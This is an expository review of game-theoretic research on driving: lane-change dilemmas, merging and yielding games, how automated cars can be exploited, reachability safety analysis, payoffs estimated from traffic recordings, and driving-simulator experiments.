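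| 0.155 and 0.211 | Lane changers | Nobody changes lanes |
| 0.194 | Lane changers | More than half the drivers stay in lane |
| 0.244 | Lane changers | Some drivers stay in lane, but fewer than half |
| 0.6 | Lane changers | Everyone changes lanes |

The full prisoner's dilemma appears at densities of 0.155, where it is slight, and 0.211, where it is more severe. Traffic at these densities can flow quickly if undisturbed, but frequent lane changes cause turbulence that can grow into a jam. In a jam, a driver who moves into a small gap uses space that would otherwise be wasted, so changing lanes helps everyone.

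At a density of 0.179, lane changing helps everyone, even though there are dilemmas at slightly lower and higher densities. The simulations are therefore better evidence that dilemmas can arise in fairly dense traffic than of exactly where they begin. The researchers also assigned each driver to a group instead of letting drivers choose whether to cooperate, and counted only speed towards their payoffs.

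*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) gives an example with a similar structure. Each spectator leaving the Super Bowl could have an automated car creep around the block to be at the kerb on time. One car doing this would be a nuisance, but 70,000 would cause gridlock.

A prisoner's dilemma is non-zero-sum, because everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But it does challenge the claim that drivers mainly need to coordinate. In the merge game, a driver who learns that the other will go has a reason to yield, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, learning that everyone else will stay in lane gives a driver no reason to do the same. A focal point or an unenforced rule therefore can't solve the problem, and drivers need penalties or some prospect of future benefit to cooperate.

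### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

In the merge game, suppose the through car is automated and always yields. The merging driver's best response is to go, which saves the merging driver 4 seconds and delays the automated car by 2. This outcome is one of the game's two pure equilibria, so a single encounter wastes no more time than it would if the automated car went first. But the automated car is always the one delayed, and if 30 drivers in a row push in front of it, it loses a minute.

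A car that usually yields is much harder to exploit than one that always does. As the last section showed, a driver should go only if the chance that the other will also go is below 3.9%. If the other car yields nine times out of ten, a driver loses 10 seconds on average by going and 3.8 by yielding.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles and Cities*, an article by the urban planning researcher Millard-Ball published online in 2016, applies this reasoning to pedestrians. On most streets, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have priority, since they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. They wouldn't have that worry with an automated car that reliably obeys the law, so they could step out whenever it had enough distance to stop. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience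 to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cyclists could also ride in front of the car, and automated cars might cut in on each other, since the other car could be relied on to brake.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's three scenarios. In the first, pedestrians take over city centres and cars drop people off at the edge. In the second, governments fine people for crossing illegally and build fences to keep them off the road. In the third, people keep driving themselves because automated cars are too slow.

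The argument assumes that people can tell which cars will yield. If automated cars looked like any others and even one car in ten had a driver who would not stop, stepping out would not be worth the risk under the merge game's payoffs. The argument also depends on the game not being zero-sum. The two sides conflict over who waits, but a pedestrian can make the car stop only because a crash would be bad for the car's owner and passengers as well.

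### Chicken over several moves

The merge game has only one move, but real drivers and pedestrians can adjust as they approach each other. Fox, Camara and colleagues developed the sequential chicken model to include these adjustments. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a pedestrian and an automated car heading for the same point on paths divided into squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square or two. They cannot stop or steer, and they can signal only through their positions. Each loses a fixed amount for every turn that passes and a much larger amount if they collide.

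Suppose the pedestrian is 3 squares from the crossing point and the car is 4 squares away. If both go slowly, they will be 2 and 3 squares away on the next turn, and if both go fast, they will be 1 and 2 squares away. If only the pedestrian goes fast, the distances will be 1 and 3, and if only the car does, both will be 2 squares away. Each of these positions starts another game.

The value of a position to each player is the average payoff they can expect from there if both play well. When the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian is *x* squares away, this value, *v*(*y*, *x*), is that of a two-by-two game whose four cells are *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1), *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2), *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2). Both players always move forward, so the game must end with a crash or with both getting through. A computer can start from these endings and work backwards to find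 the value of every earlier position.

Some positions have several equilibria. To choose one, Camara, Cosar and colleagues use a method called meta-strategy convergence, which they explain in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*. It first discards asymmetric equilibria where possible, then gives equal weight to the strategies in those that remain. That mixture may not be an equilibrium, so the players repeatedly adjust to each other's past behaviour until they settle on one. The researchers argue that two rational players would reach the same equilibrium without communicating.

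The hardest positions are those where both players are equally far from where their paths cross. Each then chooses at random whether to slow down, and becomes more likely to do so as they get closer. A collision always remains possible. Camara and Fox conclude that a car that always yields would make no progress. A car that followed the model would occasionally refuse to yield, and some pedestrians would wait because this made the threat credible, meaning that they believed it.

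The player with more to lose from a crash yields more often. Camara and Fox suggest that this gives people in a hurry a reason to buy large, heavy cars, because others will get out of their way. The advantage disappears once everyone else buys one too, and Camara and Fox suggest taxes to stop such an arms race.

The conclusion about collisions depends on the model's assumptions. Fox and colleagues derived it for players who signal only through their positions, and expected that other signals could reduce the risk. The two players are also identical and start at equal distances, with no convention for who goes first. The merge game's mixed equilibrium leads to crashes for the same reason, but its two pure equilibria do not. A car with clear priority can go first without ever hitting anyone if the other driver expects it to go.

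However, the model does show a real difficulty for automated cars. A pedestrian who visibly steps out first becomes the leader, and the car's best response is to brake. The same is true of a human driver who sees the pedestrian in time. Human drivers are threatening because they might not be looking, and nobody wants automated cars to copy that inattention.

### Deterrence without crashes

In a shorter paper, *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical and propose milder penalties that the car would use more often. In the merge game, if a driver loses *L* seconds by going at the same time as the self-driving car, the car must refuse to yield in more than 4/(*L* + 2) of encounters to make yielding worthwhile for the driver. This threshold is 3.9% for a crash equivalent to losing 100 seconds, and 33% if the only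 penalty is a fright or embarrassment equivalent to losing 10 seconds.

Camara and Fox mention horns and even jets of water, but they propose that the car make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by coming close to them. They divide the distance between the car and the pedestrian into three zones. In the closest, the car can no longer stop. In the furthest, the pedestrian can still get clear without help. In the middle zone, the pedestrian can't get clear in time but the car can still stop, so the pedestrian has to trust it to stop.

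For a car travelling at speed *v*, the closest zone ends at *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *t* is the car's reaction time, *μ* is the grip of its tyres and *g* is gravity. At 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.8, this is 4.1 metres. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the pedestrian has the same reaction time and walks at 1.4 metres per second, the furthest zone begins at 8.9 metres. Between these two distances, the car could make the pedestrian uneasy and still be able to stop. But people who know that it will always stop may get used to this, and the penalty would then lose its effect.

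Templeton (2019), in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, suggested a more drastic measure: empty automated cars could very rarely refuse to brake fully when another driver cut in illegally, causing a minor collision. One collision in 100 attempts would supposedly be enough to make drivers keep their distance. By the formula above, each collision would have to be as bad for the offender as losing about 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. A dented car and an insurance claim are surely worse than that.

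The main problems with the idea are legal and moral. A commenter on Templeton's post argued that deliberately causing an avoidable crash is a crime in the United States and would punish people who had made an honest mistake. The commenter also pointed out that a car has options besides yielding and crashing. At a four-way stop, for instance, it can inch forward to show that it intends to go, as Waymo's cars had learned to do. Templeton replied that this would stop working once drivers learned that the car would back down anyway.

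Police enforcement seems a better option. A driver gains 4 seconds by going when the other car always yields. If a fine is as bad as losing two hours, catching one offender in 1,800 is enough to cancel that gain. Templeton suggests that operators of automated cars could give the police their cars' recordings of the worst offenders. Millard-Ball's version of enforcement includes fences and fewer crossings, which might keep traffic moving but would make streets worse for pedestrians.

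Repeated encounters offer another way to discourage pushing in. Templeton's 2020 article proposes that operators of automated cars use tit for tat, cooperating by default but refusing to cooperate with anyone who has not. If one company's cars kept cutting others off, every other fleet would stop making room for them. Fleets could also recognise selfish human drivers by their licence plates. The cars would still obey the law but would stop offering courtesies such as letting the offender merge.

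In the merge game, a driver saves 2 seconds by pushing in and loses 2 seconds for each courtesy later refused. A driver who expects to lose more than one courtesy by pushing in should therefore wait. A driver may never meet the same stranger again, but could meet cars from the same large fleet several times a day. The best strategy in a repeated game depends on what others are playing, so Templeton's claim that tit for tat is the top solution to the prisoner's dilemma is too strong. In a comment on the article, Ezzat Elokda, who was studying similar systems at ETH Zurich, noted that cooperation across a whole population is much more complex than the textbook game between two players. Tit for tat also requires companies to keep records of people's driving, and it can't stop pedestrians from taking advantage of a car that must always brake for them.

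Bitar, Watling and Romano (2022), in *How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?*, doubt that punishing individual offenders would work in the long run. They ask whether automated cars could spread if human drivers exploited them. In their example, each vehicle can share priority or fight for it. Human drivers always fight against automated cars, which always give in. When nearly every car has a human driver, an automated car's average payoff is −0.2 and a human-driven car's is −0.15, so people have no reason to switch. Automated cars could spread, the paper shows, if they communicated with each other and governments subsidised them at first. The researchers chose these numbers for illustration, so the example shows how exploitation could slow adoption but not whether it will.

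### Treating other drivers as adversaries

Some safety calculations treat driving as zero-sum. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) models two cars in a pursuit-evasion game, in which the human-driven car tries to hit the automated car and the automated car tries to escape. Engineers don't think most drivers behave like this, but they reason that a car that is safe from a driver trying to hit it is also safe from a careless one.

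Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis gives a value to each possible state of an automated car and another car, described by variables such as their relative positions and speeds. The value is the smallest distance that will ever separate the cars if the automated car acts to keep this distance large and the other acts to make it small. The game is zero-sum because one car maximizes the same distance that the other minimizes. The states from which the other car can force a collision make up the "avoid set". Computers can calculate the values in advance, so the automated car only has to look them up while driving.

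Suppose an automated car is following another, both at 20 metres per second. The car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the automated car at 6. Ignoring reaction time, the front car needs 25 metres to stop and the automated car needs 33.3, so any gap shorter than 8.3 metres is in the avoid set. With a longer gap, the automated car can stop in time however the other one brakes.

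*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) contrasts pursuit-evasion analysis with a cruder method, which works out everywhere the other car could be at a future time and avoids the whole area. That area grows quickly. If the car in the example could also accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could be anywhere along a 5.5-metre stretch after one second and a 48.5-metre stretch after three. Pursuit-evasion analysis is less cautious because it assumes the automated car can react as the other car moves.

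Treating other drivers as adversaries can be too cautious to be useful. In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) analyzed an automated car driving between two human-driven ones. When both humans could act as adversaries, no state guaranteed the automated car's safety, even though it could brake and accelerate harder than the other cars. If the car in front brakes while the one behind speeds up, the space between them shrinks whatever the automated car does.

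The researchers found some safe states when they assumed that the driver behind would respond realistically to the distance ahead and let the adversary choose only that driver's reaction time. The guarantee depends on how well this assumption describes the actual driver. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) makes a similar compromise by estimating, during the drive, how extreme the other driver's actions are likely to be.

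In the merge game, a car that considers only the worst case always yields, because a crash is worse than any delay. Other drivers can exploit this, and two such cars would keep waiting for each other.

### Robots that freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a related failure, the freezing robot problem, in robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planning program classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Camara and Fox use the same name when a car stops making progress because people exploit it, but a robot can freeze even if nobody tries to exploit it.

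*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better predictions would not solve the problem, even if a robot knew exactly where each person was going to walk. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot tries to go around them all. In one run, it hit a wall while trying to get out of the way. People will often move aside a little if the robot keeps coming, but predictions that treat each person's path as fixed leave this out.

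Trautman's solution was a planner that predicted the robot's and people's movements together, assuming they would make room for each other. Trautman compared it with other planners in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. With nearly one person per square metre, it performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The approach is harder to apply to cars, because a driver at motorway speed can't make room as easily as someone on foot. It also depends on people cooperating. *Frozone* (2020), which presents another way to reduce freezing, acknowledges that a robot cannot avoid it entirely without human cooperation.

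An automated car can plan for cooperation and keep the worst-case calculation as a backup. Leung and colleagues built such a system for a full-size automated car that had to swap lanes with a human-driven car beside it. The main program planned the manoeuvre using predictions of how the human would probably drive. The safety system intervened only when the cars came close to the avoid set, and it changed the planned path as little as possible. The automated car avoided collisions even when the human drove dangerously.

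This guarantee was not perfect. In the team's earlier tests, the cars entered the avoid set every time, both in simulation and with real vehicles, because the automated car's steering responded more slowly than the calculation assumed (*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, 2018). A larger safety margin might have fixed this, but it would have pushed the automated car out of its lane from the start and prevented it from completing the swap, even if the other driver was careful.

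## What recorded human traffic shows about merging and yielding

The examples so far use made-up payoffs because nobody can look up how much delay a driver would accept to avoid a crash. Researchers try to infer payoffs from recordings of traffic, usually overhead video that shows each car's position at every moment. If the inferred payoffs are bad for both drivers when neither yields, that supports the claim that driving is non-zero-sum, but only if no other payoffs could explain the same recordings.

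### From choices to payoffs

Researchers first define a game by assuming who the players are, what they can do and what they care about. They then assume how drivers play it, for example by reaching a Nash equilibrium. Finally, they use maximum likelihood estimation to find the payoffs that make the recorded choices most likely. If merging drivers usually wait when the next car is close, for instance, the estimated payoff for merging in front of a close car will be low.

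*A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) describes a game between a merging car and a through car, which can give way by changing lanes. Each driver chooses the best response to the other's predicted action. Kita's project report, KAKEN's *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1998), says the payoffs depend on driving conditions such as time to collision, the time until two cars would collide if neither changed course or speed. Kita compared the model with videotaped traffic, and the report says it reproduced existing observations well enough to be considered valid. In a related paper, *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita assumed that drivers play mixed strategies.

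Kita assumed that merging is a non-zero-sum game, as later researchers generally have. A good fit between such a model and recorded traffic therefore doesn't show that merging is non-zero-sum unless a zero-sum model would have fitted worse.

### Merging onto Interstate 80

Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, used 45 minutes of traffic recorded in April 2005 at an on-ramp in Emeryville, California. They counted an encounter whenever the rear of a car on the ramp passed the front of a car in the adjoining lane. Of the 735 encounters, they kept the 397 in which both cars were doing at least 10 kilometres per hour. Traffic was slow, with ramp cars averaging 31 kilometres per hour and through cars 17.

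The merging driver could take the gap in front of the through car or leave it. The researchers counted the through driver as giving way if the car was slowing by at least 0.25 metres per second squared at the moment of the encounter. This rule can't distinguish a driver making room from one braking for the car ahead.

In the fitted model, the merging driver's payoff from waiting is higher when more of the ramp lane is left. The payoff from merging in front of a driver who does not give way depends on the square of the merging car's speed, which represents how severe a crash would be. The through driver's payoffs depend on speeds, the distance to the car ahead and the length of ramp lane left.

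Arbis and Dixit assumed a quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the two payoffs are close. If merging is worth *d* more than waiting, the chance of merging is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), so an advantage of one unit gives a 73% chance. The model also assumes that drivers' beliefs about each other are right on average, so each driver's chance of choosing an action depends on the other's. Arbis and Dixit started by guessing that 40% would merge and 50% would give way. They then estimated the payoffs and used them to update both percentages, repeating these two steps ten times.

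To test the model, the researchers estimated the payoffs from 70% of the encounters and predicted the other 30%, using ten random splits. Out of 119 encounters, the model predicted 44.7 merges on average, compared with 45.3 in the recordings, and 25.4 cases of giving way, compared with 23.0. But these totals are easy to match, since a model that gave every ramp driver the same 38% chance of merging would get the number of merges right without explaining any individual choice. The figures for giving way are also inconsistent. The paper reports a rate of 54% for the full sample but 19% for the test samples, a gap much too large to come from random splitting.

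### Do both drivers lose by going together?

The table shows the games that Arbis and Dixit's fitted formulas produce for average traffic conditions and for one invented case. In the invented case, a ramp car is travelling at 40 kilometres per hour with 30 metres of its lane left. The through car is 35 metres from the same point, travelling at 20 kilometres per hour, and is 10 metres behind a car travelling at 10 kilometres per hour. The merging driver's payoff is listed first.

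| Outcome | Average conditions | Fast ramp car, little road left |
|---|---|---|
| Merges, other gives way | 0, −2.48 | 0, −1.03 |
| Merges, other does not give way | 0.15, −2.00 | −2.29, −2.91 |
| Waits, other gives way | 0.43, −2.48 | −0.24, −1.03 |
| Waits, other does not give way | 0.43, 0 | −0.24, 0 |

Under average conditions, the merging driver does better by waiting and the through driver does better by not giving way, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for the through car to go first, so these drivers have nothing to coordinate. Both would be worse off if they both went, so the fitted game is non-zero-sum.

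However, both going is not the worst outcome. Here, it means that one car merged and the other did not brake, not that they crashed. Both drivers even prefer it to the outcome in which the merging driver goes and the other gives way.

The case on the right is a game of chicken, with two equilibria. The fitted model therefore contains the coordination problem from earlier sections, at least when a fast car has little road left. Arbis and Dixit do not report how many of the 397 encounters had two equilibria.

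Their model also can't show whether both drivers lose when both yield. The merging driver gets the same payoff for waiting whether or not the through driver gives way, and the through driver gets the same payoff for giving way whether or not the merging driver merges. The extra loss from a double yield in the merge game is therefore zero in this model by assumption.

### A zero-sum game that fits equally well

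A driver's choice reveals how they compare their own two actions, but not how much they like what the other driver does. Suppose we add three seconds to the merging driver's payoffs whenever the through driver yields. The merging driver is better off in those cases, but both of their actions gain the same amount, so their choice doesn't change.

This freedom is enough to turn the average-conditions game into a zero-sum one. The change subtracts 0.18 from the merging driver's payoffs whenever the through driver does not give way. It also adds 2.48 to the through driver's payoffs whenever the other driver merges and subtracts 3.28 whenever the other driver waits. In the order of the table, the merging driver's payoffs become 0, −0.036, 0.426 and 0.243, and the through driver's become 0, 0.48, −5.76 and −3.28. Apart from rounding, the second set is the first multiplied by −13.5, so the drivers'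 interests are directly opposed. Yet each driver's incentives for choosing between actions are unchanged, so the model predicts the same behaviour.

The same adjustment can't make the game of chicken zero-sum, because it can't change how each driver responds to the other. In chicken, each driver becomes less willing to go if the other goes. In a zero-sum game where each driver has two actions, if the first driver's going makes the second less willing to go, the second's going must make the first more willing.

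If each order of passing is an equilibrium, and a driver who alone chose differently would do worse, no zero-sum game can have the same best responses. If there is only one equilibrium, the drivers' choices may not show whether the game is zero-sum. In Arbis and Dixit's formulas, the other driver's refusal to give way makes the merging driver less willing to go only when the car ahead in the through lane is at least 16 kilometres per hour slower than the ramp car. Judging by the average and spread of the speeds, this was true in a little under half the encounters.

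### How well other merging games predict

Arbis and Dixit cite two earlier Nash equilibrium models that researchers also fitted to field observations. In a 2007 model by Liu, Xin and colleagues, the merging driver wants to join the motorway as soon as it is safe, while the through driver wants to keep a steady speed. One calculation finds the equilibrium for a given set of payoffs, and another adjusts the payoffs to bring the predictions closer to the recordings. In 2015, Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar published a lane-changing game with incomplete information, in which drivers may be unsure of each other's payoffs. The through driver in their game can also respond by changing lane.

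Other researchers have tested how well game models predict individual drivers' choices. *Game Theoretical Approach to Model Decision Making for Merging Maneuvers* lets the driver behind the gap yield or block, and its model correctly predicted 84% of choices on separate data. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) treats the merge as a series of games and correctly predicted about 86%.

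These rates are less impressive than they sound, because predicting that nobody would merge would have been right 61% of the time in Arbis and Dixit's sample. A fair test would also compare the merging games with a model that doesn't use game theory. *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006) estimates one from detailed trajectories in congested traffic. The model assumes that merging drivers accept any gap above a critical size, which varies with the situation, and it covers normal merges, forced merges and merges where the other driver makes room. If such a model predicts equally well, the accuracy of a merging game is not evidence that drivers reason about each other.

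*Interactive Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2022) argues that game-theoretic studies such as Kita's give little insight into how an encounter unfolds, because they simulate behaviour instead of recording it. That reason is too strong, since Kita did use recordings, but a one-shot game does leave out most of the encounter. Arbis and Dixit, for example, classify the through driver by the car's acceleration at a single instant.

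### Do drivers turning at junctions play an equilibrium?

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models of how drivers reason. The researchers filmed a busy junction with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada, from a drone and modelled drivers' left and right turns as 12,526 games. In each game, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a path. Their payoffs combine progress, distance from other cars and respect for pedestrians' right of way, using weights the researchers set by hand.

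Some models assume that drivers ignore what others want and pick the action with the best possible result, or the one with the least bad worst case. Others mix such drivers with more sophisticated ones who respond to them, which is called level-*k* reasoning. A third group assumes a pure Nash equilibrium with occasional mistakes. The equilibrium models fitted best overall when they assumed that drivers considered several paths the other car might take. When they assumed that drivers considered only one, the equilibrium model predicted worst of all 25 models. Accuracy varied more between situations than between models, and no model was best in every situation.

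In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) then studied 1,678 turning encounters from the Waterloo junction and from junctions in Germany. The table shows how often the main models matched what drivers did, as a range across left and right turns in the two sets of recordings.

| Model | Encounters matched |
|---|---|
| Wait if that is safe enough, otherwise go | 82–92% |
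| Equilibrium, or any other action that is safe enough | 53–90% |
| Best response to drivers who follow simple rules | 51–65% |
| Pick the action with the best possible result | 33–44% |
| Level-*k* reasoning with mistakes | 18–44% |

The simple waiting rule did best, which is unsurprising because turning drivers generally have to give way to oncoming traffic. Drivers may still have been playing an equilibrium, since yielding is the turning driver's best response when everyone expects that driver to yield.

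The comparison was also uneven. For most of the models, the researchers counted a match if some level of caution would explain the driver's choices. The equilibrium model matched only if drivers were assumed to be very reckless, with average safety standards between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the level-*k* model with mistakes, the researchers used settings from earlier work and counted a match only if the model gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least 50%.

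*Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) later tested a stricter rule under which drivers always wait for others. The rule predicted drivers' behaviour less accurately than the other models at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. Drivers evidently give way most of the time, but the exceptions depend on the situation.

### Why recordings don't settle the payoffs

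The 2023 paper also tried to estimate how drivers weigh safety against progress, a task it describes as "inherently under-specified". In one example, a driver is waiting to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress. If *w* is the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on progress, waiting is the best response when 0.5*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) is at least −0.9*w* + (1 − *w*), which requires *w* to be at least 39%. But if the driver picks the action with the best possible result, a weight of 35% is enough. Waiting is therefore consistent with a wide range of weights, whether or not the driver is thinking about the other car.

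Sarkar and colleagues found weights that explained the driver's choice in all 4,396 of their games, whichever way of reasoning they assumed. Because the weights could be adjusted to fit every choice, the fit is not strong evidence for any particular payoffs. They also tried a version that could fail to fit, in which drivers ignore progress until an action is safe enough. Under Nash equilibrium, this version explained 68% of the games at junctions, 97% at roundabouts and all of those at crossings. Estimating the weights did improve predictions for encounters left out of the estimation, so the weights capture something about drivers even if they don't identify drivers' payoffs. Other models add a weight for the other driver's payoff, called social value orientation, which gives them one more way to explain why someone made room.

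Maximum likelihood estimation is also harder when a game has several equilibria. Either driver may go first in theory, but the theory doesn't specify how often each does, so the researcher must add a selection rule to give the recorded choice a probability. Sarkar and colleagues pick the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff. This makes the calculation possible, but it means adding two people's payoffs, which may not be in the same unit. Sarkar and Czarnecki checked that every manoeuvre game in their data had at least one pure equilibrium, but they do not report how many had more than one.

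The payoff for a crash is the hardest to estimate, because drivers almost never choose to crash. Suppose drivers in the merge game follow Arbis and Dixit's formula for mistakes, with one unit of payoff per second. If a crash were as bad as losing 20 seconds, a driver who knew that the other would go would still go about once in 66 million encounters. If it were as bad as losing 100 seconds, this would be rarer still, so a recording of a few thousand encounters would look the same in both cases.

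Researchers therefore have to assume much of this penalty. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a merging program that estimates how much another driver values speed over comfort from whether their car speeds up. But the program's penalty for both cars going, or both yielding, is fixed in advance. Sarkar and Czarnecki's model scores safety from −1 to 1 and progress from 0 to 1, with equal weight. The difference between hitting another car and keeping well clear of it therefore counts at most twice as much as the difference between standing still and driving 100 metres. No reasonable driver has those preferences, yet the best-fitting of the 25 models were built on them.

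## What experiments with human drivers show

Recordings of real driving don't establish the drivers' payoffs, but in an experiment researchers can set some of them, for example by giving both drivers the same penalty for a crash. They can also choose where each car starts. This lets them test whether two people with a shared interest in not crashing manage to agree on who goes first without talking, and what they base that order on. The results can't show that real driving is non-zero-sum, because the researchers created the shared loss themselves.

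### Two people and one merge point

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people controlled two cars on converging lanes. Participants saw both cars from above on a computer screen and used pedals to speed up or brake, while the computer steered. Each pair sat in the same room with a divider between them and music in their headphones, so they could communicate only through their cars' movements.

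Each run began in a tunnel, where participants could see both cars' speeds but not change them. They then had 50 metres to settle who would go first before the lanes merged. If neither changed speed, they would collide. The researchers told participants to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and said that neither car had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated if a driver strayed from the starting speed, and a collision brought a 20-second penalty, longer than a whole run. As in the merge game, drivers lost much more by crashing than by adjusting to each other.

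Each pair drove 110 runs, ten from each of 11 starting arrangements. The arrangements differed in the cars' speeds and in their projected headway, which is how far one car would be ahead of the other at the merge point if both kept their speed. The cars collided in 28 of the 990 runs. In the rest, the starting arrangement largely determined which car went first. When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time. In five of the other ten arrangements, the same side went first in every run. In a sixth, the same side went first in all but one run, and in the remaining four, one side went first in a large majority of runs.

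Drivers were more likely to go first when they had more headway, but less likely to when they were faster at the same headway. In the fitted formula, each metre of projected headway multiplies a driver's odds of going first by about 3.2, and each extra metre per second of speed divides them by about 30. This formula predicts that a driver with a 2-metre advantage and equal speed goes first about 91% of the time, while a driver who is 0.8 metres per second faster, with no headway advantage, does so about 6% of the time.

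The researchers explain this odd result by what the drivers saw. If two cars are due to reach the merge point together, the faster one has to start further back, so both drivers saw the slower car in front when they left the tunnel. When a faster car left the tunnel level with the other, it was due to arrive 4 metres ahead, and the formula gives it an 87% chance of going first. The car in front seems to have served as a focal point. Participants couldn't have used a rule about left and right, because the researchers randomly mirrored what they saw.

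### How the pairs settled the order

The researchers also measured how long it took until the cars were no longer on a collision course. The median time was longest when neither driver had an advantage and shortest when the cars had the same speed but one had more headway. It also took longer when the driver at a disadvantage went first. If one driver was 0.8 metres per second faster and 4 metres ahead in projected headway, the fitted formula gives about 0.5 seconds when that driver went first and 1.8 seconds when the other did.

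In most runs without a collision, one driver sped up as soon as they gained control and the other slowed down. If two drivers choose independently and with the same probability of going, they make opposite choices at most half the time. So the participants probably based their choices on something they could both see, as drivers do at a traffic light.

Drivers can also avoid a collision more easily if both act. Suppose two cars are each 40 metres from the merge point, travelling at 10 metres per second. If one driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for one second while the other brakes equally hard, the first car will reach the merge point 6.4 metres ahead, which is enough for a car 4.5 metres long. If only the first driver acts, the lead is 3.2 metres and the cars are still on course to collide.

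Unlike strangers on a motorway, the drivers in each pair had 110 chances to learn each other's habits. If the pairs had relied on private habits, such as one partner always going first, the order should have varied a lot between pairs, but it mostly didn't. From an even start, the estimated chance that the left driver would go first was between 37% and 54% for eight of the pairs and 24% for the ninth. But every pair could still have learned through repetition that the car in front goes first.

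### Why the researchers doubt that drivers optimise

Many game-theoretic models assume that drivers constantly adjust their speed to maximize their payoff, which would usually produce a smooth curve when speed is plotted against time. The participants' plots instead had straight lines and sharp corners, because people held a pedal at one level and then abruptly changed it. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it stops working, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The researchers advise against relying on game theory to predict what drivers will do.

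The plots are good evidence against continuous optimisation but weaker evidence against the merge game. A driver who chose the best response to what the other seemed to be doing, and then held the pedal still, would produce the same straight lines. In nearly all the runs, one driver also went first and the other followed, as in both pure equilibria.

The researchers also criticise models that explain who goes first by drivers' individual preferences. In most of their arrangements, the order was the same whoever was driving, so preferences could matter only when the cars started nearly level. They point to a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of recorded merges, which labelled drivers "courteous" if they let a merging car in and "rude" if they overtook it first, though some of the "rude" drivers may simply have been in front.

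*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) proposes a model in which drivers communicate with each other and respond to the risk they perceive. The model does not assume that drivers are rational.

### Braking to send a message

In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined several psychological theories into one model of drivers and pedestrians. They started with five things people are known to do at crossings and asked how complicated a model had to be to reproduce each one.

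The simplest version looks half a second ahead. It rewards progress and penalises collision courses, high speed, hard acceleration or braking, and ignoring someone else's priority. The table shows which behaviours this version could reproduce and what the researchers added for the others in their most successful model.

| Behaviour | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding | Short-term payoffs |
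| Pedestrian starts crossing before the yielding car has stopped | Short-term payoffs |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary and stops well short of the crossing | Long-term payoffs and anticipation of the pedestrian's response |
| Driver speeds up when refusing to yield | Long-term payoffs and anticipation of the pedestrian's response |
| Pedestrian hesitates before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | Errors in judging where the car is |

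Stopping short is the clearest case of communication through motion. Suppose a driver is 40 metres from a crossing and travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour). Braking at about 2.2 metres per second squared is enough to stop at the crossing, while braking at 2.8 stops the car 8 metres short. The harder braking makes the pedestrian more willing to start, which helps the driver because, once the driver has decided to yield, the best outcome is for the pedestrian to cross quickly. A model with a horizon of only half a second misses this benefit.

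Uncertainty about when the car will arrive is another cause of the pedestrian's hesitation. The pedestrian may be just as likely to overestimate the time available as to underestimate it, but an overestimate can be fatal, while an underestimate leads at worst to a needless wait. Averaging over these errors makes crossing less attractive, so the pedestrian slows down even when there is enough time.

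The researchers compared the more complex versions of the model with 7,200 trials in which 60 people decided when to cross a virtual road. When an approaching car yielded, people tended either to cross early or to wait until it had almost stopped. Only versions in which the simulated pedestrians combined uncertain observations and built up evidence before acting reproduced both of these peaks in crossing times.

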